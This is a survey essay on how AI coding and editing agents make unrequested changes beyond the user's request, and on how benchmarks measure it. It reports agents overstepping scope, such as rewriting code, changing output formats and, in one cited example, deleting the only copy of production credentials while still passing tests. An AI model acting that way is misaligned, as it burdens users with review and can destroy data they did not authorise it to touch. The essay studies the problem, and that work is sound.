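# Unrequested changes by AI agents that edit existing content, and how to measure them

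## What an unrequested change is and why it lowers precision

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads files, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. People increasingly use such agents to edit existing content, such as code repositories, slide decks, web pages and contracts. Over-generation means making changes to existing content beyond those the user's instruction calls for. For example, a user asks for a new headline and the agent also replaces the photograph. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 responded to a one-line bug by adding 60 lines.

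The extra material may be good, but the old content usually reflected somebody's decisions, and that person now has to read the whole diff (the list of differences between the content before and after the edit) to find out which of those decisions remain. Software engineers have studied this extra work the longest. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger changes took reviewers longer and the size of a change predicted defects. It also notes that reviewers may welcome some extras, such as unrequested tests. A change therefore counts as extra if it goes beyond the request, whether or not the user minds it.

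The comparison depends on scope, meaning the set of things the request permits the agent to change. Scope includes both what the request states and what a reasonable reader would infer from it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as authorised if the prompt allows it "explicitly or implicitly". Much of the difficulty in measuring over-generation comes from deciding what a prompt implicitly allows.

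### Failures that resemble it

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for office files. In one task, an analyst asks an agent to correct California's electricity total for one month in a workbook and in the slides that report it. An agent that corrects only the workbook has missed a requested change, or under-edited, while one that corrects both but also rewrites the raw source records has made an unrequested change, or over-edited.

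An agent can also attempt the right change and get it wrong. In another of Wu and Wu's tasks, the operator of one product reported that the product had replaced an averaging formula with a constant. The displayed number was correct but would no longer update when the data changed.

Some unrequested changes are accidental. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edited the right cells in eight of Wu and Wu's spreadsheets, but in all eight a hidden worksheet named Lists also became visible. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to reveal it, and a side effect of rewriting the file seems more likely. A diff lists this kind of change alongside a needlessly rewritten paragraph, without showing which one the agent intended. Measurements of over-generation therefore usually include some accidents, and it is hard to know what share they make up without reading the agent's record of its actions.

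### What researchers call it

Papers on code mostly use the term "over-editing". Zhu and colleagues use it for a repair that works but changes more code than the smallest fix would, while Goel and colleagues use it for the general tendency to change more than necessary. The term has spread to other media. Wu and Wu apply it to office files, *WebCompass* (2026) lists it among the errors models make when repairing web pages, and *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) reports an "Over-edit" rate for slide decks.

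The term "over-editing" does not always mean the same thing. In *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents keep user documentation up to date, it means editing the documentation at all when a software change gave no reason to. Qu and colleagues, who study coding agents that delete or rewrite files the user never mentioned, use the terms "overeager" actions and "scope expansions". Researchers in automatic grammar correction use "over-correction". The term "over-generation" does not seem to be established in any benchmark for web pages, slides or designs, although it suits them better than a word that began with code repairs.

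### Precision, recall and preservation on one page

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to change the headline and date on a web page with 12 elements. The agent makes both changes correctly, but it also swaps the main image, rewrites two paragraphs and recolours a button.

Edit recall is the share of the requested changes that the agent made, here 2 of 2. Edit precision is the share of the agent's changes that the user requested or the task needed. The agent changed six elements and the request covered two of them, so precision is 2/6, or 0.33. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.5 here. Preservation is the share of elements left intact among those that should have stayed the same. Ten elements fell outside the request and six of them are intact, so preservation is 60%.

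These figures depend heavily on the unit counted. Suppose the new headline has six words and the new date has three. If the agent also replaced 40 words in each of the two paragraphs, it changed 89 words, only nine of which the user requested, so precision measured in words is about 10%. If it replaced one word in each paragraph, it changed 11 words, and precision is about 82%.

| Unit of count | Precision | Recall | F1 | Preservation |
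|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/2 | 0.50 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Words, with 40 replaced in each paragraph | 9/89 = 0.10 | 9/9 | 0.18 | 320/400 = 80% |
| Words, with one replaced in each paragraph | 9/11 = 0.82 | 9/9 | 0.90 | 398/400 = 99.5% |

Counting words instead of elements in the heavy rewrite lowers measured precision and raises measured preservation, though the page is the same. A word count also leaves out the image and the button. But an element count treats one swapped word the same as a rewritten paragraph. Kim and colleagues use a larger unit, the whole slide. Their Over-edit rate is in effect one minus precision, so five stray changes on one slide count the same as one.

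F1 sets a fixed trade-off between precision and recall, but the right trade-off depends on the user. An agent that changed only the headline and missed the date would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. It would score higher than the agent that made both requested changes and altered four other things. Work on grammar correction generally reports F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. On that measure, the first agent scores 0.83 and the second 0.38.

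*Encode Errors* (2026) shows the trade-off between precision and recall in real data. Its method picks better worked examples for the model's prompt, which cut false corrections on a Romanian test set from 1,603 to 1,153. On English text, compared with examples picked at random, precision rose from 49.2 to 54.3 while recall barely changed (58.0 to 58.5). On Estonian, precision rose from 6.5 to 9.0 but recall fell from 18.1 to 14.2, so the model left more real errors uncorrected.

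Making a requested change incorrectly also lowers precision, so low precision alone does not prove over-generation. If the agent in the invented example had also typed the wrong date, precision would fall to 1/6 and recall to 1/2, because the wrong date would count as neither a correct edit nor a fulfilled request. To tell the two problems apart, someone has to check where the unmatched edits are.

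### Why a success score stays high

Most benchmarks report whether the agent completed the task. This is close to measuring recall, since it checks what the user asked for and little or nothing else. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. The 60-line answer that Zhu and colleagues describe passes the same five tests as the one-line fix. Such checks can also miss changes much more harmful than unnecessary code. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent asked to tidy a folder can delete the only copy of some production credentials and still pass in full, because the folder is tidy.

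A preservation check affects the total score only in proportion to its weight. In the easiest tier of Wu and Wu's benchmark, preservation of other content carries 10 points out of 100. When they added one unrelated change to each of 50 correct outputs, the average score was still 90. Under their strict verdict, which requires every check to pass, all 50 outputs failed. However, the strict verdict doesn't distinguish one stray change from a completely failed task, since both score zero.

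Reporting preservation alone doesn't work either, because the surest way to preserve a page is to leave it untouched. *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on editing web pages from narrated screen recordings. Qwen3.8-27B had the best "No-damage" score, 82.94 out of 100, but scored 7.56 for making the requested edits. Even the combined score, which gives preservation a weight of one fifth, rewards inaction a little. Nemotron 3 Nano made almost none of the edits and still had a combined score of 16.64, of which about 14 points came from not damaging the page.

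*Vector-Bench* (2026), which tests edits to the code behind vector graphics, treats preservation as "part of the specification", equal to the requested change. By that standard, the 34 model endpoints it covers produced partial repairs much more often than faithful ones.

### Deciding that a change was extra

To calculate any of these numbers, someone must first sort the diff into requested and extra changes. Researchers do this by comparing the result with a reference edit, checking whether protected content changed, removing each change to see whether anything breaks, or asking a judge.

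A reference edit is a known correct change. Zhu and colleagues create reference edits by planting one or two small bugs in working Python functions, so the smallest fix is to undo the planted bugs. They measure how far the model's output is from the buggy input, then subtract the same distance for the reference fix. A result above zero means the model changed more than the fix needed. This measure can overstate unnecessary changes because a problem can have more than one good solution. When they audited 100 passing repairs with large excess, they found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The rest of those cases were valid alternative fixes.

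Outside such planted tasks, the reference has to come from people, who also make changes the task doesn't require. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) uses services that Microsoft's developers had moved to a new platform. It matches each line the agent edits to a line in the developers' change and computes precision and recall from the matches. But the developers' changes also contained unrelated material. One included settings that later turned out to concern only that service, so an agent that correctly left them out would have lost recall. The paper therefore keeps only the parts of the history that match a written description of the task. *WordInferBench* (2026) avoids the mismatch by deriving the instruction from the changes. GPT-5.2 receives a list of changes to a Word document and writes the user's instruction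 from it, and is told to include every change and add none.

Annotators mark what must not change, and a program compares those parts before and after the edit. This check needs no reference answer, so it suits media where an edit can have many acceptable results. If a user wants two charts "the same size", for example, any common size will do. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) applies the check to 1,740 edits to graphics, charts, web interfaces and slides, measuring how closely the output matches the input everywhere outside the allowed region. Extra changes inside the region need a separate check, for instance when the agent rewrites the headline as asked but also turns it red. Kim and colleagues withhold a full pass from any slide on which a target object changed in some way beyond the request.

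In the simplest case, none of the text should change. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in professional Chinese writing, includes texts with no errors, so every edit to them is unnecessary. With one retrieval-based method, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 edits per 100 characters on these texts, more than the 0.72 per 100 that a perfect corrector would have made on the texts with the most errors in the collection.

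For code, researchers can also test whether a change was needed by removing it. Goel and colleagues split an agent's patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, revert one block at a time and rerun the tests. A block counts as needed if a test fails without it. They call the share of needed blocks necessity precision. Measuring it requires good tests but no reference edit. Judged by the tests alone, 33% of the code blocks in human developers' patches looked unneeded. That fell to 3% when the researchers also compared the program's behaviour with and without each block. They therefore treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on true excess, and they grade developers' patches the same way for comparison.

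The method can also count unnecessary changes as needed, because it reverts blocks one at a time. Suppose an agent adds a superfluous helper function and a line that calls it. Reverting only the function breaks the program, so the function counts as needed, even though both could be removed together. The paper acknowledges that groups of blocks may be removable even when single blocks are not.

The remaining option is a judge, now usually another language model, that scores the result against written criteria. Han and colleagues give their judge a list of all differences in the page's HTML and have it rate the collateral ones as low, medium or high damage, with penalties of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. They add up the penalties, divide by 0.15 times the number of changes (or by 1, if that is larger) and subtract the result from 1. On the invented page, a judge might rate the swapped image high, the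 two paragraphs medium and the button low. The penalties would then total 0.65, and the page would score 0.35. Oddly, the division means that an agent that makes only low-damage changes never scores below about 0.67, however many it makes.

The criteria determine what a judge's score covers, and the score's label can be misleading. For slides, *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) deducts points for unnecessary changes, up to a cap. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), on revising marketing content, scores "task-intent alignment" by whether the text suits the intended audience, topic and goal, so a revision could rewrite every sentence and still score well. Its separate "revision preservation" score covers content the user didn't ask to change, but also gives credit for completing the requested change.

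### Changes that a request implies

All of these methods are hard to apply to changes that a request implies but doesn't state. Suppose a user asks two agents to rename a chapter in a long report, and the old title also appears in the table of contents and in two cross-references. The first agent updates all four places, and the second changes only the chapter heading. If the scope is the heading alone, the first agent has a precision of 1/4 and the second has a precision of 1. If the scope includes the other three places, the first agent has perfect precision and recall, while the second has a recall of 1/4. Most people would surely prefer the first agent's edit. It is less clear whether they would also want an agent to revise the chapter's opening paragraph if it played on the old title.

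Benchmarks mostly deal with this by listing an edit's consequences in advance. *LEDGER* (2026), which covers edits to documents with cross-references and dependent sections, attaches a list of expected modifications to each of its 1,900 test cases. Wu and Wu count "specified consequences" as part of the authorised change, so an agent that corrects the electricity total must also update the chart and the written conclusions. In another task, the user redefines a late flight as one delayed by 15 minutes or more. One product updated the rule but left a flight delayed by exactly 15 minutes labelled as on time. Wu and Wu also separate what the agent must change from what it may change. They do not try to work out every dependency in a file, so their lists may omit consequences that the people who wrote them missed.

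In visual design, a request can imply more changes than it states. *SMART-Editor* (2025) reports an analysis of 200 real edits and describes structural changes, such as inserting or reordering items, that force updates in several regions at once. Adding a section to a poster, for example, requires moving something else to make room. A plain count of moved elements would treat these necessary moves as unrequested changes.

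Sometimes an agent must decide whether the request implies any change at all. A new configuration option calls for an update to the user documentation, but a speed improvement that nobody can notice does not. *DoGBench* found agents making mistakes in both directions. Some took an internal name that sounded user-facing as proof that the documentation had to change, then looked for somewhere to put the text. Others dismissed a real public feature as an implementation detail because of the folder its code was in.

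Kim and colleagues allow for cases where people could reasonably disagree about what should change. They sort the objects on each slide into targets, which must change; forbidden objects, which must not; and acceptable objects, which may change in stated ways or stay as they are. If a user wants a new font for "all body text", footnotes may or may not count as body text, so the agent can change their font or leave it, but it must not change their size or wording. The chapter's cross-references could also be classed as acceptable if nobody could agree on them. Of the 183 tasks, 32 needed the acceptable category. When Kim and colleagues rescored every system with the acceptable objects treated as forbidden, and again with them treated as targets, the success rate of their own system fell by up to 5.5 percentage points.

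## Code edits requested in plain language, and what tests fail to notice

Many code edits involve one file and one instruction. For example, a developer selects a function and types "add error handling here", and a model returns a new version. Researchers usually score the new version with tests, small programs that run the code and check that it behaves as intended. Two benchmarks, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, use this setup with instructions that people wrote, but only CanItEdit also tries to measure unnecessary code.

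### CanItEdit and its measure of untested code

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents 105 Python tasks written by eight experienced programmers. A third of the tasks involve fixing errors, a third improving existing features and a third meeting new requirements. In one, the model must change a class that represents a group of four rotations so that it represents a group of eight. Each task includes the original code, a correct edited version and hidden tests. The tests run every line of the correct version, and at least one of them fails on the original.

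Every task has two versions of the instruction for the same edit. The "descriptive" version averages about 82 tokens (words or pieces of words) and explains the change in detail, as a plan written by another model might. The "lazy" version averages about 36 tokens and is closer to what users type. GPT-4, the best model in the original results, solved 63.3% of the tasks with descriptive instructions and 52.0% with lazy ones.

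Cassano and colleagues also introduced a metric called ExcessCode, the fraction of changed lines that the tests do not run. They calculate it only for answers that pass, and leave out any problem that the model never solved. The reasoning is that a passing answer probably didn't need any new lines that never ran.

Suppose a user asks for a check on an input value in a 20-line file. The model adds the two lines that the check needs, and the tests run both. It also adds a six-line helper function that nothing calls. Python runs the function's first line when it loads the file, but never runs the other five. Five of the eight changed lines therefore never run, so ExcessCode is 5/8, or 0.63.

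The Python code in the paper's appendix instead divides the number of untested lines in the whole file by the length of a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, which also lists unchanged lines. In the example, the comparison has 28 lines, so the score is 5/28, or 0.18. As printed, the function would stop with an error because it tries to take the length of a Python object that has none, so the published figures probably came from a slightly different version of the code.

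The unit of those figures is unclear. Neither formula can give a result above 1, yet one model in the results table has an ExcessCode of 2.79. The figures may be percentages, like the pass rates beside them. If so, GPT-4's score of 0.15 on descriptive instructions means that the tests missed one or two lines in a thousand.

The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Cassano and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less excess code, but their own EditCoder models scored 0.14, 0.36 and 0.33 on descriptive instructions, from smallest to largest, with standard errors between 0.09 and 0.21. In *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code Editing* (2025), the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.31 on descriptive instructions and 0.41 on lazy ones, both higher than GPT-4's scores. The paper describes ExcessCode as a number of lines, not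 a fraction, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

Even with a settled formula, untested code would be only a rough sign of unrequested code. If the model in the example had added a line that called its helper function, the tests would probably have run the whole function and ExcessCode would have fallen to zero, but the user would still have an extra function to read. A model that needlessly rewrites a function can also score zero if the tests run the new version. Deleted lines never count as untested, because they are no longer there to run. If deletions count as changed lines, deleting unrelated code improves the score of an answer with untested lines, because those lines become a smaller share of the changes.

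The metric can also penalise code that the user wanted. If the user asks for code to handle a network failure, and the model writes a correct handler for a rare kind of failure that the tests never trigger, the metric counts those lines as excess. The tests cover every line of the programmers' own solution, but another good solution may have branches that theirs lacks.

ExcessCode is measured only on answers that pass the tests, so a weak model's score comes from the few problems it can solve. The smallest StarCoderBase model scored 0.00 on lazy instructions, but only 5.5% of its answers passed.

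### EDIT-Bench and requests from real use

Tasks that researchers write themselves may be tidier than the requests developers make at work. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and Shar, 2025) uses requests collected from nearly 500 developers through an extension for the VS Code editor. Each problem includes the developer's instruction, the surrounding code, the highlighted section and the cursor position. The recorded requests came without tests, so five programmers wrote tests by hand.

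The collection has 108 core problems, mostly in Python and the rest in JavaScript. Most of the original instructions were in English. GPT-4o translated them so that each problem exists in five natural languages, for a total of 540. The later conference version, *EditBench*, has 545, presumably because it has one more core problem. New features make up 43% of the core set, modifications 27%, bug fixes 22% and optimisations 8%.

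The model receives the whole file with the highlighted part marked and writes the whole file out again, so it can alter any line, including lines far from the request. An answer succeeds if it passes all the tests for that problem, and the score does not depend on how much else changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 leads the leaderboard that Chi and colleagues maintain, solving 64.8% of the full set and 66.7% of the core problems. The newest models listed date from 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well current models would do.

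The highest published result seems to be 68.6%, which *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 445 of the problems. Its system uses one GPT-4.1 agent to plan the edit, another to make it and a third to run the tests. If a test fails, the editing agent gets a description of the failure and tries again, up to three times. Only 51.2% of the answers passed at the first attempt. The models on the leaderboard had one attempt and no test results, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 68.6%.

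Tarshish and colleagues also tell their editing agent to apply the plan literally and preserve unrelated code. They report that none of the system's errors were regressions, meaning changes that break something that used to work. But they looked for regressions only among failed tasks. An answer that passed the tests but damaged code the tests did not cover would have counted as a success, and nobody would have examined it further.

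### What the 2026 audit found

*Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited the tests of CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench. In a catalogue of 180 code benchmarks, these were the only two that test single-file edits with human-written instructions.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur ran every test suite (the set of tests for one problem) and recorded its coverage, the share of the code's statements that run during the tests. Measuring coverage requires a correct solution to run the tests on. CanItEdit supplies one for every problem, but EDIT-Bench does not, so for each EDIT-Bench problem they picked a model that had passed all the tests and had it generate answers until one passed again. This gave them 91 working solutions for the 108 core problems.

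| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per problem, median (mean) | 13 (14.7) | 4 (4.7) |
| Coverage of the whole file, median (mean) | 100% (99.8%) | 40% (48.7%) |
| Coverage of the edited lines, median (mean) | not reported | 85.7% (64.9%) |

Fourteen EDIT-Bench problems have a single test. In a typical problem, more than half of the file never runs during testing. A model could rewrite that part and still pass, unless the change stopped the file from loading or the tests inspected the text of the code.

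In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that 59% of "low-coverage" test suites would not detect changes outside the requested edit. These suites belong to the 39 EDIT-Bench problems where the tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines. For each problem, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur gave Claude the instruction, the original code and the tests. They asked, among other things, whether the tests would catch a model that made the requested edit correctly but also modified code that should have stayed the same. The 59% corresponds to 23 suites, about a quarter of the 91 they could run. The audit gives no such figure for the other 52 or for CanItEdit.

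The figure also depends on a model's reading of the tests. Nobody added extra changes to correct answers and ran the suites to see which ones the tests missed. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur acknowledge that such an experiment would be better evidence, and the hand checks they describe in detail cover only four of the 39 suites. The coverage measurements are more reliable because they come from running the code. They support the same conclusion, but they don't show how many suites would miss a given change.

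One problem from the audit shows how tests can miss an unrequested change. The user asks for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, and the tests count the dropout layers. A model that added these layers correctly would still pass if it also changed the size of the image patches that other layers process, even though that change would produce a different network.

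Some test suites do seem to catch damage. In another problem, the user asked for a new method called save_table, and five of the 12 best models also deleted the existing print_table method. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur say this is why no model solved the problem, though they do not explain what the other seven got wrong.

The tests can also reject good answers. No model solved any of 15 core problems, and the audit attributes 11 of these cases to faults in the benchmark. One test expects the squares of 1, 1, 1 and 2 to add up to 5, when they add up to 7. Another rejects a standard way of logging errors because the code doesn't contain one exact phrase. In a third problem, the Chinese instruction uses a word that can mean either "a function" or "functionality". All 12 models added the behaviour to an existing loop, but the tests required a separate function. If those 11 problems are effectively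 unsolvable, the highest possible score on the core set is about 90%.

Chi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the audit or a correction.

### Checking that only the requested edit was made

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur conclude that both benchmarks are better at confirming that a model made the requested edit than that it changed nothing else. A test for the requested edit can be narrow because the instruction specifies what to look for. Unrequested changes are harder to test for because they could be anywhere in the file. In the dropout problem, a test suite would need to check the size and order of every other layer, and the person writing it would have to think of that.

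How much this matters depends on how often models make such changes. The audit describes them as routine, citing a study of Transform Code, an editing feature in Google's internal programming tools. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) includes an example from that feature of a suggested edit that simplified what the code did, probably against the developer's wishes. One example does not establish a rate, and a rate cannot be calculated from CanItEdit or EDIT-Bench either.

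Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur recommend that future benchmarks add tests of existing behaviour, report the coverage of edited lines, and confirm that each suite fails on the original code and passes on a correct edit. They cite CanItEdit as proof that high coverage and this fail-then-pass check are practical. Those two measures would help detect missing changes more than extra ones. A suite that fails on the original code can detect that the requested edit is missing, but it may not detect an unrequested addition. Full coverage means that every line ran, but the tests may not have checked what each line did.

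Better tests would still miss extra changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as renamed variables, rewritten comments or a restructured loop, but the developer has to read them all. Goel and colleagues look for unneeded changes by removing each one and rerunning the tests, but this method also depends on what the tests check.

Other experiments suggest that the size of an edit can vary without a matching change in test results. In *CROCODIL* (2026), five models edited code that they or one of the others had written. The amount of code they changed depended on whether the code was their own, but the share of edits that passed every test did not consistently depend on this. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) reports that patches often pass tests despite leaving in code that the original developers had removed. This is a missed change rather than an extra one, but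 tests fail to catch it for a similar reason, since leftover code often does nothing that a test would detect.

Comparing the code itself avoids this problem. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), models had to infer a developer's goal from a partial edit and continue the edit. Leading general-purpose models changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 1.5 for models trained on real developers' edits. These numbers may be different when a user states the request, because here the developer gave no instruction and the models had to guess the scope.

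Human reviewers can also apply a stricter standard than tests do. For *ChartRevise* (2026), which covers edits to the code behind charts, two computer science students reviewed 200 pairs of edited charts. They could call an edit exact only if it met every requirement and contained no "gratuitous change". They recorded gratuitous changes separately from unmet requirements to distinguish edits that did too much from those that did too little.

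## Repairing code when the smallest fix is known

A request such as "add error handling here" has many acceptable answers, so it is hard to say how much code the agent needed to change. Researchers can judge this more exactly for bug repair if they plant the bug themselves, as described earlier, because they know how small the fix could have been.

Two benchmarks from 2026 work this way. Zhu and colleagues compare the whole repaired function with the buggy one. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each bug separately and counts the changed lines that helped to fix it. Zhu and colleagues ask only for a fix, which shows what a model does by default, whereas Chai and colleagues tell the model to make minimal edits, which shows how well it follows that instruction.

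### Measuring the excess

Zhu and colleagues started with 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. They altered each solution in one or two places, choosing from 14 kinds of change. For example, they replaced `<` with `<=`, turned `range(n)` into `range(n+1)`, swapped a plus for a minus or removed a check for an empty list. They kept only altered versions that failed the original tests. The functions have about 10 executable lines on average and 34 at most. Half of the planted bugs can be fixed by changing one token, and none requires changing more than two lines.

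The model receives the task's specification, the buggy function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It may not change the function's signature, default arguments or docstring. If its answer passes the tests, Zhu and colleagues compare three versions of the function: the corrupted one (C), the reference repair (G) and the model's output (M). They define d(X, Y) as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer version. The excess distance is then:

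excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the buggy function has 40 tokens and the fix changes one of them, so d(G, C) is 1/40, or 0.025. The model replaces five tokens and adds 20, returning a 60-token function. Its distance from the buggy version is 25 edits divided by 60 tokens, or 0.417, and the excess is 0.417 − 0.025 = 0.392.

Because of the division, the score depends on the function's length. The same 25 edits in a 400-token function would give an excess of only 0.057, although the developer would have just as much new code to read. The score also ignores comments and formatting, which Zhu and colleagues strip out first, so a model could rewrite every comment and still have an excess of zero.

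Some short additions make code much harder to follow, so Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity, which is the cognitive complexity of the model's version minus that of the reference repair. Cognitive complexity is scored by adding points for branches and loops, with more points for nested ones. In its standard form, an `if` statement adds one point and a second `if` inside it adds two. Fixing the planted bugs requires no new structure, so any increase is probably unnecessary.

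### Large repairs for small bugs

The 60-line answer described at the start came from this benchmark. GPT-5.4 was repairing an off-by-one error, and it deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same buggy function to 20 models, five times each. Among models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so fixing the bug did not require a large rewrite.

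The full evaluation covers 50 configurations, since many models ran both with and without extended reasoning. On average they passed the tests on 81.5% of the tasks, and their passing repairs had an excess distance of 0.195. These are results for some of the models without extended reasoning:

| Model | Tasks passed | Excess distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
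| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 |

GPT-5.5 had more than four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 and added about nine times as much complexity. Zhu and colleagues use GPT-5.5 to argue that a good pass rate can hide large edits, although its pass rate was about average. A single repair can pass despite large edits, but models with higher pass rates mostly had less excess. All 17 configurations that passed at least 85% of the tasks had an excess below 0.15, and all seven that passed fewer than 75% had an excess above 0.26.

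Newer models have not always made smaller edits. Among Anthropic's models without extended reasoning, the excess fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models made little progress, with an excess of 0.310 for GPT-4.1, 0.397 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 0.299 for GPT-5.5.

On tasks that a model solved both with and without extended reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced excess editing for most models, though Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly larger edits with it. The effect on complexity was less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 added less complexity with reasoning, while GPT-5.5 added considerably more.

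Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits either. Zhu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder family from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Pass rates generally rose with size, but the excess increased from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. It rose similarly, from 0.135 to 0.155, in a separate run with slightly different prompts. The smallest models solved so few tasks that their excess scores mean little.

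Errors in slice bounds, such as taking `x[a+1:b]` instead of `x[a:b]`, led to the largest rewrites, with an excess of 0.353, even though models passed 87.4% of those tasks. But only three of the 568 changes planted in the main set were of this kind, so the figure probably rests on very few programs. Off-by-one list indexes (0.244), reversed sort orders (0.239) and wrong comparison operators (0.210) also ranked high. Inverted conditions added the most complexity, at 1.46 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these bugs are ambiguous, since a wrong index can look like a sign that the code needs protection from bad input in general, and the model then adds that protection as well as correcting the index.

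### What the extra code does

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues examined 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. These came from five frontier models working on a larger set of 2,000 corrupted functions. GPT-5.5 helped design five categories and then labelled every repair without seeing which model wrote it. A repair could have several labels.

| Category | Share of the 530 | Example |
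|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | One condition was wrong. GPT-5.5 added JSON parsing and handling for strings, lists and single values. |
| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops. |
| Contract drift: changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote CPU measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line. |
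| Feature accretion: extra plotting or reporting | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added an analytic curve, mean lines, a legend and a grid to a plot. |
| Dependency fallback: backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a hard-coded list of stopwords. |

Contract drift matters most to anyone who uses the code. GPT-5.5's repair passed the tests, but it would break a program that reads the CPU log line by line.

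The 530 repairs are the extreme cases, about 6% of the 8,195 that passed. About half of all passing repairs had an excess of 0.1 or less, and a third had none. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530. Without its repairs, defensive generalization falls to 53.0% and data-flow rewrites become the most common category, at 69.7%. A nearly minimal diff can still contain an unrequested change in behaviour. Among repairs with an excess above zero but no more than 0.1, 17.9% changed the function's outputs or side effects, while only 2.4% rewrote the data flow.

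Zhu and colleagues checked the labels with other models, not with people. Five models largely agreed on feature accretion (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement) but much less on contract drift (0.40). The labels seem to pick out something specific to large edits, since 98.3% of the repairs with no excess received no labels.

Zhu and colleagues explain over-editing as a mismatch between the model, which acts as if the user had asked for robust code, and the benchmark, which checks whether the model restored the original. Robust code often needs input checks and fallbacks, which would explain why these are so common among the unrequested changes. The best evidence for this explanation is that edits shrink when the prompt asks the model to keep the original code.

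The wording of the request may also contribute. "Fix and complete my function" could suggest that something is missing, and the full specification gives the model enough to rewrite the function. But every model received the same prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made small repairs, so the wording can't account for the differences between models. Training might explain them. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct repairs made more correct repairs as training went on, but its edits also grew larger.

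### Precision and recall for each bug

Excess distance gives one number for a whole repair, and only if the repair passes, so it can't show that a model fixed one of two bugs with a small edit and missed the other. Chai and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure such partial repairs.

Chai and colleagues asked language models to plant the bugs. Each model received a task, a correct solution, a type of defect and a choice of lines, and had to add, delete or modify one line so that the program failed its tests. The researchers then combined up to four such bugs in one program, at least three lines apart so that fixing one would not affect another. In a pilot, they had tried mechanical changes like those Zhu and colleagues use, but frontier models scored at least 90% on both pass rate and precision, which left little room to compare them.

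To score a repair, a program matches each planted bug with the nearest corresponding block of the model's edits. It then builds a version of the code with the model's edits for that bug and the reference fixes for all the others. If this version passes the tests, the model has fixed the bug. Recall is the number of fixed bugs divided by the number of planted ones.

Precision is the number of changed lines that earn credit divided by the number of lines the model changed. In the strict version, a fixed bug earns as many lines of credit as its reference fix has. This is harsh on a model that finds a sound fix one or two lines longer, so Chai and colleagues add a tolerance, written ε. They search the model's edits for the smallest continuous part that still fixes the bug, and give credit for that part up to the length of the reference fix plus ε:

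precision = sum over fixed bugs of min(needed lines, reference lines + ε) / all changed lines

For example, a 30-line program might have one-line bugs on lines 5 and 20. A model corrects line 5, replaces line 20 with three lines that are all needed for its version of the fix, and tidies four correct lines elsewhere, for a total of eight changed lines. Both test versions pass, so recall is 2/2. Strict precision is (1 + 1)/8, or 0.25. With a tolerance of 2, all three lines that replace line 20 count, so precision is (1 + 3)/8, or 0.5.

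If only one of those three lines were needed, the search would find that line, and precision would drop back to 0.25. If the model's fix for line 20 did not work, recall would be 1/2 and precision 1/8, while an ordinary test score would be zero. If the model replaced all 30 lines with a correct new program, at most six lines in total could be credited to the two bugs, so precision would be at most 0.2.

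### Results on short and long bugs

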